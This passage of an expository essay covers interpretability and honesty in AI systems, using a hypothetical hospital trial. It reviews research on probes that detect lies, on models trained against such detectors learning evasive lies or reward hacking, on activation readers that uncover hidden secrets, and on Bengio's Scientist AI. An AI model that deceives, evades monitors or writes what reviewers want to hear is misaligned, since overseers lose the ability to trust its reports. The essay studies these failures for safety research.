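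Whether this matters depends on what people want the explanation for. If the hospital only wants to predict or control the system's forecasts, any explanation that lets it do so is enough. Williams and colleagues make a related point about biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies cells, and neither has the single correct description. But the competing explanations of the alarm network are at the same level and disagree about what it computes. One might say that the system computes the drift, then what the reviewers would like to read, and then the report. Another might leave out the step about the reviewers. Even if both predicted the same reports, the hospital would still need to know which is right, because only the first describes a system that adjusts its reports to please the reviewers.

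### When the network has no such concept

A reading can also be wrong because the network may not represent what the reader is looking for. Suppose the hospital's system tracks a single quantity, the fall in readings that the drug didn't cause. Faulty meters contribute to this fall, but so do patients who relax once they are used to the cuff. If nearly all the past trials with such a fall had a faulty meter, a probe for faulty meters would pass its tests by detecting this quantity. In a new trial where the patients had only relaxed, the probe would report a fault, and the engineers would open a working meter.

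More careful fitting wouldn't help much, because this network has no separate pattern for faulty meters.

It is also unclear what would make a pattern stand for one thing and not another. Williams and colleagues compare this with the long-running philosophical question of what makes a mental representation be about cats rather than cat-shaped things. One answer is based on the inputs that produce the pattern, and another on the pattern's effect on the output. These can give the same pattern different meanings. For example, the hospital's pattern might appear mostly in trials with faulty meters, while its only effect is to lower next week's forecast.

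Deception is a harder concept to match than a faulty meter. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the study of neural networks with neuroscience, suggest first settling what counts as lying for an AI system and when a system could be capable of it. The next questions are which procedure the system follows when it deceives, and whether it represents the truth and the intention to deceive separately. Only then would researchers ask which parts of the network carry out that procedure. They observe that most interpretability research has concentrated on the last question and neglected the first. If a network has no single state that corresponds to an intention to deceive, a probe for one will detect something related instead, such as an instruction to lie. The support for this third kind of error is mostly conceptual, though, because an experiment would have to establish which concepts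 a large network has, and researchers are still trying to find that out.

### Training on a detector's verdict

A probe may catch lies that human raters miss, so developers have a reason to use it in training. Suppose the company that makes the hospital's system trains ten versions. Two write honest reports and eight hide faulty meters, and a probe catches seven of those eight. If the company picks a version at random, the chance of getting one that hides faults is eight in ten, but the probe would usually reveal this. If the company picks only from the three versions that pass the probe, the chance falls to one in three. The hospital is then more likely to get an honest system, but if it gets a dishonest one, the probe will miss it.

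Training does something similar with many small changes to the weights, strengthening whatever raises the reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied whether it produces honesty or evasion. Each of their roughly 65,000 examples has background information, a question and two answers, one of which contradicts the background. In one example, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable material to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

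The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used its verdicts to label the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the probe caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2, on the assumption that ordinary raters prefer a lie they don't notice. If the probe caught 70% of lies, a model that lied without regard to the probe would average

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1

points per lie, so honesty would pay far better. Lying would pay only if the probe caught fewer than a third of lies. But when a model produced several answers to each question and learned from their predicted scores, more than 85% of its answers were deceptive once the probe caught fewer than about 75%. The average over all lies was irrelevant, because training could favour the particular lies that the probe missed, and those were worth 2 points each.

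A more sensitive probe led to honesty instead. In one comparison, a model trained with a probe that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its answers, while one trained with a probe that caught 57% lied in 93%. Training on fixed pairs of answers also helped, since the model cannot try out its own answers and learn which ones get past the probe. With this method, the rate of deception stayed below 25% for realistic probes.

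The researchers could also penalise the model for departing from a reference model that was mostly honest. Training then maximised

score − β × (distance from the reference model),

where the distance measures how much the two models' probabilities for their answers differ. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, increasing β brought deception down towards zero. With one that caught about 90%, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave recommend combining these conditions and keeping another monitor out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

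It is unclear how far this carries over to larger models. Probes tend to be more accurate on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn what a probe misses. Strong penalties for departing from a reference model may be impractical when training leading systems.

### Which network the probe reads

In that experiment, the probe read the activations of the original model as it processed each answer, not those of the model in training. The model in training therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations, only by changing the wording of its answers. The probe in effect rated the text, using another network's activations to do so. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice tasks, uses the same arrangement and notes that the model can't raise its reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads.

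Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, applied probes to Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as it trained on three tasks with flawed scoring. In one task, a patient's question suggested a diagnosis, and the model earned partial credit for agreeing even when the diagnosis was wrong. Penalising answers that the probe flagged shifted the model's activations but often failed to stop the unwanted behaviour. Models trained to evade activation monitors can do so without changing their behaviour.

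The researchers made artificial detectors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing some at random, so the detectors were 90% or 70% accurate with no pattern to their mistakes. These did as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. This supports the explanation for Cundy and Gleave's results, since a model can't learn to favour the answers a detector misses if the detector misses them at random. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform during training.

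When the detector was a probe, discarding the flagged answers worked better than penalising them. With discarding, the activations didn't shift, but some models still learned the unwanted behaviour because the probe had missed part of it from the start. It also helped to lower the probe's cut-off, which caught more of the behaviour but raised more false alarms, and to add easier problems that the model could solve honestly. Together, changes like these reduced the medical model's rate of false agreement to about that of a model trained without the flawed scoring, with little loss of accuracy.

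The same approach did poorly when models wrote biographies and earned points for detail, whether or not it was true. The probe caught 68% of the bad answers in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned. Wong and colleagues tested one small model. They advise developers to design the scoring carefully whichever monitor they use.

Some people in AI safety call using interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique". Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Qwen study, disagrees in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He doesn't know whether the technique would do more good than harm in leading models, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He also expects it to be very awkward to add to companies' current methods for training those models, so he sees no imminent risk or benefit.

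### The same pressure on text and activations

Whether a system's activations are outside its control depends on how developers trained it. If they never trained it on a reader's verdict, it is under no pressure to give that reader a good impression. If they make the verdict part of the reward, the pressure depends on what the reader looks at.

| What training rewards | Pressure on the text | Pressure on the activations |
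|---|---|---|
| Reports that reviewers rate highly | Towards what reviewers believe or can't check | Only what producing the text requires |
| Reports that pass a probe on a fixed copy of the network | Towards wording that the probe passes | Only what producing the text requires |
| Reports that pass a probe on the network itself | Towards wording that the probe passes | Also towards activations that the probe passes |

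Reviewers who rate reports are also a kind of lie detector. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that reviewers' ratings could produce honest reports if the reviewers catch nearly every falsehood, but the reviewers of the blood-pressure trial would not catch that many.

Companies routinely train language models on people's ratings of their text, while training on a probe's outputs is still uncommon enough to avoid. But developers can lose this advantage of probes without putting one in the reward, for instance by using a probe to choose among ten versions of a model. Avoiding both practices removes the training pressure that could make the probe misleading, but it doesn't prevent the errors that Bolukbasi and Geirhos found in ordinary networks.

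A hospital can't learn this history from the activations. It would have to ask the company whether any detector's verdicts were used in training, which network the detector read, and whether anyone had used the detector to choose between versions. Bengio and colleagues' proposal requires a similar assurance that nobody trained the Predictor on how people react to its answers.

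## Readings that are themselves written by a model

A probe for faulty meters helps only a hospital that already suspects its meters. Reviewers with no particular suspicion would want to ask an open question, such as what the system has concluded about the fall in blood pressure, and get an answer in sentences. Activations are lists of numbers, so researchers now train language models to describe them in sentences. These readings don't depend on what the system under study says. But like written explanations, they are written by a model, which can invent details.

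### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt set out the basic method in *LatentQA* (2024). Training a reader requires activations whose content is already known, so they plant the content. A commercial language model writes an instruction for the target, the model they want to read, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. It also writes questions and answers about the instruction. The target then processes the instruction or a conversation that follows it, while the researchers record its activations. They train a second language model, the reader, to produce the prepared answer from the activations and the question. In one pair, the question asks about the assistant's tone and the answer is "Formal and professional".

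According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, one limitation of the method is that this training may not carry over well to new cases. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tried to improve this by training on a more varied set of about a million examples. They kept Pan and colleagues' questions and added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. In a third task, the reader gets the activations for a short stretch of text and predicts the words just before or after it. Any text can supply examples for this task, so nobody has to write the answers.

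Their reader, called an activation oracle, starts as a copy of the target. To query it, researchers write a prompt with a question and a row of question marks as placeholders, one for each list of activations. While the oracle processes the prompt, they add the target's activations at the placeholders. If h is the oracle's own list of numbers at a placeholder and v is the list from the target, the oracle continues with

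h + |h| · v / |v|,

where |h| is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), the lengths are 5 and 20, and the result is (3, 9). The target's list affects the direction of the result, but its size makes no difference. The oracle then writes its answer one word at a time, like any language model.

### What the oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Each oracle had learned only from the original model's activations, before the secret training. Twenty of the models gave users hints towards a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Another model followed instructions hidden in an encoded string and never revealed them. The oracle scored 59% on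 this model, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The best method that used only the model's output had the model complete a message beginning "The secret is", and the oracles did at least as well as this method on two of the three kinds of secret.

The oracles also gave some indication of what a model had learned in retraining. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of a version trained to give, for example, risky financial advice, then gave the oracle the difference and asked what was happening in the text. An auditing program could usually identify the subject of the training from the oracle's answers, about as well as it could with an earlier method that needed tuning for each case.

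An oracle that finds the secret word 21% of the time is wrong about four times in five, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. The researchers acknowledge that it often guesses, because they did not train it to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training to reduce invented and vague answers. They describe the capability gains as marginal, though the oracles became much more convenient to use.

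Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell which answers to trust. Asking four oracles to state their confidence as a number didn't help. For free-text answers, the best guide was to ask twenty times and see how often the answers agreed. Listing the possible answers and having the oracle score each one was more accurate, but this requires knowing the possible answers in advance, and the hospital's reviewers hadn't thought of a faulty meter.

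### A reader trained without an answer key

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a reader without prepared questions and answers. They use two copies of the target. The first, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations into a written description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the list. The score for the pair is

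1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activations).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.70. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the target, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that had produced each list of activations. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

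Researchers have used the descriptions to reach findings they could check. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

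Other findings are harder to confirm. The descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude believed it was being tested when its text didn't mention this. The researchers can't observe that belief directly, so they checked whether the descriptions varied as expected. Such descriptions were more common for test conversations than for real ones, and less common after the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic.

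### Useful descriptions with invented details

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. A text about a singer explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The model-written description of the activations conveys that the text is revealing someone's real name, but gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

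To measure how common this is, they had a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the text. In another test, they gave the model only the description and had it pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. The table shows the results for four readers that Anthropic released.

| Target model | True continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
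|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Most of the claims in the descriptions fail the check, yet the descriptions contain enough information to pick the right continuation nearly every time. When Lek and colleagues trained three readers themselves, the share of bad claims rose as reconstruction improved. They attribute this to training, which rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. A modified training method slowed the increase, but it too rewards descriptions only for what they convey about the activations.

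The check compares claims with the text, not with what the network computed, so these percentages are not quite error rates. If the hospital's system computed that a meter might be faulty, but the records didn't settle the matter, a correct description of that computation could count as unsupported. This limitation can't explain the three different real names given for one singer, though.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the theme of the text. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, 64% of the claims that Anthropic's reader for Opus 4.6 made about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about people or things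 and 24% of its claims about details. A description of the hospital system's activations might therefore point correctly to a measurement problem and wrongly blame a torn cuff. Reviewers could treat the description as a lead but couldn't quote it as the system's conclusion.

### Where the words come from

The words in a description could come from the activations, from the reader's training, or from the reader's guesses about the text.

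The Alignment Forum post tested the effect of training by changing the summaries that Claude writes at the start. In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The main training soon removed the sentence, because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. In another version, Claude had to make every statement false. The resulting reader reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one (0.68 against 0.70), but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The share of the normal reader's claims that were plausible also fell during the main training, from 21% to 7.6%. The false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for the reconstructor. These tests used one small model, but they show that a description can be false and still get a good reconstruction score.

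Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether a reader needs the activations to answer questions such as which currency a country in the text uses. On Llama 3, a reader trained by Pan and colleagues' method answered 64% correctly, and so did the same language model given the text and the question but no activations. On a second model, the version without activations did better (68% against 61%).

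They then trained a target on biographies of invented people, so that the reader couldn't have learned the answers in its own training. The reader got none of the answers right, although the target had learned the facts. With more ordinary names, the reader seemed to base its answers about favourite foods and countries on the names, even when the researchers had shuffled the facts so that the names no longer predicted them.

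In the reverse test, the reader had been trained on the invented people and the target had not. The reader still answered 12–45% of questions correctly, depending on the topic. Some of this was probably luck, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the rest could only have come from the reader's own training.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on shuffled facts with their more broadly trained oracles. The target saw only a sentence giving the person's name. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, while an untrained copy answered about 5%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The oracles had never seen these facts, so the improvement over the untrained copy suggests that some of the words came from the activations. But the targets answered more than 80% of open questions about the same people when asked directly, so asking works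 much better for facts that a model isn't hiding.

Another test is to change the description and see whether the target changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it to be about a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the target's activations. Claude then usually ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although the researchers count the edit as successful only about half the time. This is evidence that the description reflected a real plan for the rhyme, since an invented detail would be unlikely to have that effect.

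The hospital could do something similar with two versions of its records, one in which the twelve placebo patients' readings fell and one in which they stayed level. It would give the reader the activations from each version and ask the same question. If both answers mentioned a faulty meter, the idea probably came from the reader's training or the wording of the question.

If only the first answer mentioned the meter, the activations must have made a difference. But the reader could have recovered the records from the activations and worked out the drift itself. Li and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a model to reconstruct the original text from activations. A second model, given only the reconstruction, answered most kinds of question about as well as the reader. If the reader did this, the hospital would have a second analysis of the trial but wouldn't know whether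 its own system had detected the drift. A more informative test would leave the records alone, change the system's internal pattern for "faulty" to "sound", and check whether the reader's answer changes too.

### What a model can't put into words

A network may be unable to report some of what it uses. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using the tool behind the earlier swap of "spider" for "ant". The tool produces a ranked list of single words that the activations make the model more likely to use later. No second model turns these words into sentences, so there is less room for invented detail, but people have to interpret the list. For a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored it, the words included "reward" and "bias".

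Gurnee and colleagues tried to rebuild activations from a small number of these word patterns, usually no more than 25. These reconstructions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the remaining variation could affect what the model reports, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped its choice for another item of the same kind at every position in the text.

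| What the researchers swapped | Replacement among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word patterns themselves | 88% of trials |
| The part of each concept's representation that word patterns can rebuild | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The remainder accounted for about 93% of the variation in a typical concept's representation. Its effect on the answer fell to zero when the researchers also stopped it from affecting the word patterns in later layers.

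A model can use information that isn't in this reportable form. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared on the tool's lists. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while the model read the same passage. The hospital's system might similarly lower its forecasts for the east ward without having anything like "faulty meter" available to report, and asking about the meter might make it available.

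A separate reader receives all the activations, so it doesn't have exactly this limitation. But it learns to describe activations from examples written in words, and may have no way to express a pattern that people have never named. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from an oracle's ability to turn it into the right answer. If an oracle doesn't mention the meter, that is only weak evidence that the system hasn't represented the fault.

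The 10% figure is a share of variation, not of information, and the tool covers only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of what a network knows can't be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call the tool approximate and incomplete. They found that when the reportable part was suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. A system that reasoned its way to hiding the drift might therefore leave more readable traces than one that had only learned a habit of not mentioning wards.

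### Showing examples instead of sentences

People can also learn from a network without a written description. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it may have concepts that players have no names for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and showed four top grandmasters chess positions that exemplified them. All four got better at solving such positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that human players lack, but that people can learn it.

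A chess position can't contain an invented name, and players can check a proposed move by playing on. The grandmasters' improvement shows only that their idea of a concept helps them solve the positions, not that it matches AlphaZero's. Four grandmasters are also a very small and unusual group. This kind of reading also depends on human choices, because the researchers have to decide which positions to show.

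The hospital could show reviewers, without a caption, the patients for whom some pattern in the system's activations is strongest. If these included the placebo patients on the east ward, someone might think of the meter. But the reviewers might also see a theme that isn't there, as the annotators did with random directions in BERT.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, return to verbal explanations, with the model as the teacher. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation, work out what a player already understands, and set puzzles slightly beyond it. They think these conversations could help people keep up with systems more knowledgeable than they are, but accept that the approach depends on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool for a deceptive one. A system that tracks what the hospital's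 reviewers know and believe could explain the drifting meter to them very well, but it would also be tracking which report they expect.

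## When an AI-written theory states what a human reviewer would conclude

A system that models what its reviewers know can use that knowledge to teach them something new or to write the report they would have written themselves. If reviewers' scores shape its training, writing whatever a competent reviewer would accept will score at least as well as writing the true theory. In the vault example, the human simulator likewise matched people's labels at least as well as the direct translator.

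A theory of the blood-pressure trial written this way would hold up under careful reading. To score highly with reviewers, the system would have learned to include a plausible mechanism (such as relaxed blood vessels), an effect that matches the group averages and a frank paragraph on limitations. It might even raise the twelve awkward placebo patients, because a competent reviewer would ask about them, and explain them in a way that reviewer would accept. Reading more critically wouldn't help much, since the system would have been trained to satisfy critical readers. The true theory might well read worse, because reviewers would have to accept, on the evidence of 22 patients out of 400, a fault nobody has seen.

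### Keeping the claim apart from the fact

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by changing what the system learns from. Nobody scores its theories. Reviewers' past verdicts enter the data as communication acts, and the Predictor has to explain why the reviewers wrote them. Published scientific theories are treated the same way. The Predictor can use one as a hypothesis, but it has to weigh it against measurements and proofs, however many scientists agree with it.

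In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the data accurately record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, but the claim itself gets a tiny probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. Repeating the claim wouldn't make it much more probable. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) summarises Bengio's view in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, saying that if many people say the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they have a false belief.

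Most text consists of claims, so the Predictor would rarely see factual syntax outside mathematics and measurement, and might not learn to use it elsewhere. The Explainer must therefore include "X is true" among the possible causes whenever someone in the data wrote X. The Predictor has to give that statement a probability, which affects how well it predicts what people wrote. Training can then improve its estimates of facts that appear in the data only as claims.

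At the hospital, the record would be "the reviewers wrote that the drug lowers blood pressure". Suppose reviewers who see an 8-point gap between the group averages would write this with probability 0.95 if the drug caused the gap and 0.90 if drift in the meter did. Their verdict favours the drug by only about 1.06 to 1, because they would probably have written it either way. The readings from the 22 patients who separate the theories are much stronger evidence. If each reading is only twice as likely under the drift theory, and the readings are independent, together they favour that theory by 2²², or about four million to one.

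People could then ask the Predictor two questions. It would give "the reviewers would write that the drug lowers blood pressure" a probability of about 0.90. If the two theories started out equally probable, it would give "the drug lowers blood pressure" a probability of less than one in a million. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explains that asking what somebody would say gets the same kind of answer a language model would give. He expects that asking about the fact directly will reveal what the system has concluded.

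The separation works only for statements that are either true or false. "Red is the best color" stays in the data as a record of what someone said, and a reviewer's remark that "the evidence is convincing" might have to stay there too.

### Why a fact might explain the claims better

The proposal assumes that, with enough data, the most probable causal theories will usually rely on facts about the world as well as facts about who said what. Part of the argument concerns compression, meaning how few bits a theory needs to account for the data. Suppose 200 articles discuss a drug, and 180 of them say it works. A theory in which the verdicts have no shared cause needs one bit for each, or 200 bits. If the fact "the drug works" leads each article to say so with 90% probability, the verdicts take about 94 bits. Writing down the fact might take another 30, for a total of about 124.

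Facts also constrain one another. If the meter drifts, that should show up in the readings of every patient on the ward, in next week's readings and in what the engineers find inside. Records of what people claim constrain one another much less, because two people can contradict each other and both records will still be true. The paper adds that beliefs usually have causes in the world, so a theory that includes those causes should predict what people write better than one that starts from their opinions.

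They also assume that the difference between "X is true" and "someone wrote X" will carry over to subjects where the Predictor's training data contains only claims. Language models already understand new sentences made of familiar parts, and they expect a Predictor trained on similar data to do the same. It might learn what "is true" adds to a sentence about meters, which engineers have checked, and apply that to a sentence about why a government fell. But they accept that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a statement in factual syntax refers to what people intend.

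Bengio and colleagues call these two assumptions "empirical adequacy premises" and give informal arguments for both. Experiments must validate them if factual syntax is to be useful in areas without direct factual data.

### Answering "unknown" instead of something false

Bengio also argues that such a system could be trustworthy without reporting everything it knows. He treats the Predictor as a classifier with three answers: "true" if the probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. Every statement it trains on is either true or false, because contextualisation has turned doubtful claims into accurate records of claims. He expects that, with enough data and computing power, it would learn which statements follow from the data. It might confirm only the conclusions that people could have reached, or it might go further. At worst, it would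 answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, but people could trust a "true" or "false". He doesn't claim that this solves ELK, but he thinks it is enough for safety because people can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

In the 2026 paper's formal version, a failure occurs when the Predictor is confident and the posterior is not. With the tolerance set at 0.1, that means an answer above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, or an answer below 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.10, so the two differ by more than 0.05. The paper assumes that, as training continues, the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions people ask it. The share of failures must then vanish too.

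The three-line proof depends almost entirely on assuming convergence even on questions whose answers nobody has checked, which is what Christiano and colleagues doubted. A system that had learned to write what a competent reviewer would accept would violate this assumption. It could match every verified statement in its training and then answer "true" about the drug, although the posterior is close to 0. Bengio's worst case is a Predictor that stops where human deduction stops, but a system that simulates human reviewers would also repeat people's confident mistakes.

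A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly could still be confidently wrong if the hospital had left the wards out of its records. If the drug theory took 7 fewer bits to write than the drift theory, it would be 2⁷ = 128 times as probable, and the Predictor would give a false statement a probability above 99%.

Most questions that matter, such as whether a treatment will harm someone next year, have no definite answer yet. Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead. The data and the starting assumptions determine that probability, so the statement "The probability of harm, given the data, is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, and the argument about confident answers applies to it.

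In practice people would need a margin for the Predictor's error. If its answers are within 0.02 of the posterior, an answer between 0.92 and 0.93 means that the posterior lies between 0.90 and 0.95. No answer could establish that the posterior lies in an interval narrower than 0.04. The paper leaves measuring the error to future work.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The data record what people claimed without endorsing it | Correct sorting of the sources, at any scale |
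| Confident answers match the posterior, apart from a vanishing share of questions | Unlimited training, and the assumption that answers converge on the questions people ask |
| Confident answers about what follows from the data match what endless data would imply | Unlimited training and unlimited, informative data |
| A probability lies in a stated interval | A known limit on the Predictor's error, which shrinks only with more computing power |
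| "X is true" means what people intend by it | An assumption about what happens with enough data and computing power |

The interval question also depends on the last row. If "the drug lowers blood pressure" had come to mean "a careful reviewer would accept that the drug lowers blood pressure", the Predictor could give a correct interval for the probability that a reviewer would accept the claim, rather than for the probability that the drug lowers blood pressure.

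### What "X is true" could come to mean

Training affects a statement's meaning only indirectly, by adjusting the Predictor until the statement's probability fits with everything else, and more than one meaning might fit. In standard formal logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which fixes what its words refer to. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in this logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. Someone who only wants a teacher's answers to come out true can therefore choose the interpretation to suit the answers.

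The same problem affects attempts to interpret a network from a teacher's answers. Suppose a network computes a million yes-or-no quantities that have nothing to do with meters, each as likely to be "yes" as "no" on any trial. If a teacher states whether the meter was faulty in 20 trials, about one of the million will match all 20 answers by chance. A training method that looks only for a match could select that quantity as the one that means "the meter is faulty". With 40 answers, the chance of any such match falls to about one in a million. But a quantity that tracks what the teacher believes will match every answer, so more answers from the same teacher won't rule it out.

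In the Scientist AI, the interpretation has to fit much more than a teacher's answers. Bengio and colleagues expect paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements, deductions and information about sources to anchor each statement's meaning. They argue that a Predictor that gave a statement a hidden meaning would need a longer description, and would have to explain the data better to make up for it. But several of these anchors would fit a reviewer's opinion equally well. A careful reviewer who accepts that the drug works will accept it in French too, and will reject the claim that it doesn't. Only evidence that doesn't depend on human judgement, such as measurements, can show that the reviewer is wrong.

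When someone at the talk asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named the possibility that the meaning of the latent variables "somehow drifts into some other thing". He has arguments that this shouldn't happen, but can't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the statements mean what they would mean to an ordinary language model. That test would catch a Predictor that used "meter" to mean "ward", but it might not catch one that used "true" to mean "accepted by careful people", since the two meanings agree in most of the text a language model learns from.

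The 2026 paper argues that scattered misreadings wouldn't make the system dangerous, because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. It also says that a Predictor unsure of a statement's meaning would probably give a less confident answer. Neither point would help the hospital much if the Predictor had confidently misread the one question about the drug.

### Data the reviewers never saw

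The best reason to expect the Predictor to use the intended meaning is that a real cause also has to predict data the reviewers never looked at. Suppose the Predictor takes "the drug lowers blood pressure" to mean that a careful reviewer would accept the claim, but still predicts patients' readings as though the drug worked. Its predictions for the 22 patients would then be poor. If each reading is half as likely as it would be under the drift theory, encoding the readings takes one extra bit per patient, or 22 bits. The same rule for interpreting "is true" applies to every other statement, so the extra bits increase with every case in the data where reviewers were wrong and a measurement shows it. The Predictor already needs a model of reviewers to explain what they write, and using that model to interpret "is true" would shorten its description only once. With enough measurements, the extra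 bits should outnumber the bits saved.

One weakness in this defence is that the Predictor might not use the statement about the drug to predict the readings. Its network could compute the drift internally, predict every reading correctly and leave "the drug lowers blood pressure" to mean what reviewers accept. The requirement that the Explainer's statements contribute to the predictions discourages this but doesn't rule it out, as Bengio and colleagues concede.

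The other weakness is that the reviewer can be imagined as better informed. "A reviewer who had seen all the measurements would accept X" predicts the 22 patients as well as "X is true" does. The two statements differ only where the evidence would mislead even that reviewer, or where no one could understand the right theory. The difference wouldn't matter in the blood-pressure trial, because an informed reviewer would find the fault, but it would matter for theories that no person could have worked out.

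Existing experiments provide only indirect evidence on this. Language models learn by predicting text, which rewards compression in much the same way. Mallen and colleagues' probes recovered correct answers from models whose output was wrong, while Farquhar and colleagues' method found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Predicting text therefore seems to give networks representations of both facts and opinions. Neither study shows which of the two a Predictor would learn to associate with "X is true".

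### An experiment that could decide it

Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the same question in several wordings, checking whether contradictory statements get compatible probabilities, and checking whether changing "X is true" to "someone wrote X" changes the answer as it should. A Predictor that reported a consistent reviewer's opinions could pass all of these tests. They also suggest using factual syntax on kinds of statement that the Predictor has seen mostly as claims, which comes closest to showing whether it reports the truth or a reviewer's opinions. That test works only if the researchers know the answers and people have been wrong about some of them.

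A simulated world would meet both conditions. Researchers could generate 20,000 trials in which they know whether each drug works, along with reports by simulated reviewers who look only at group averages. In some trials a meter drifts, and the data include engineers' checks written in factual syntax. In others the pharmacy mixes up the pills, and the data contain only the patients' readings and the reviewers' mistaken reports. The researchers would train a small Predictor from scratch on these data, then ask it about the pharmacy trials in factual syntax.

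| Answer to "this drug works", where the reviewers wrongly accepted it | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Factual syntax kept its meaning on a new kind of fault |
| Near the middle | The Predictor is withholding judgement or lacks the evidence |
| Close to 1 | "Is true" has come to mean "reviewers accept" |

The researchers would also ask the Predictor whether the reviewers would write that the drug works. If it couldn't answer correctly, it wouldn't have learned to model the reviewers, and the researchers could learn little about the worry from its other answers. They could repeat the training without the forced truth variable to see whether forcing it matters, and vary the number of engineers' checks to see how much verified data the Predictor needs before its answers stop following the reviewers. To test the harder case, they could make the simulated reviewers more thorough,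 or leave the concept of a mix-up out of everything the reviewers write.

According to 80,000 Hours, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the Scientist AI objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune existing open models. The models trained from scratch would provide the cleaner test, because an existing model has already learned from human text that what is true and what careful people accept usually match.

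## Does training to match a posterior remove the reason to persuade?

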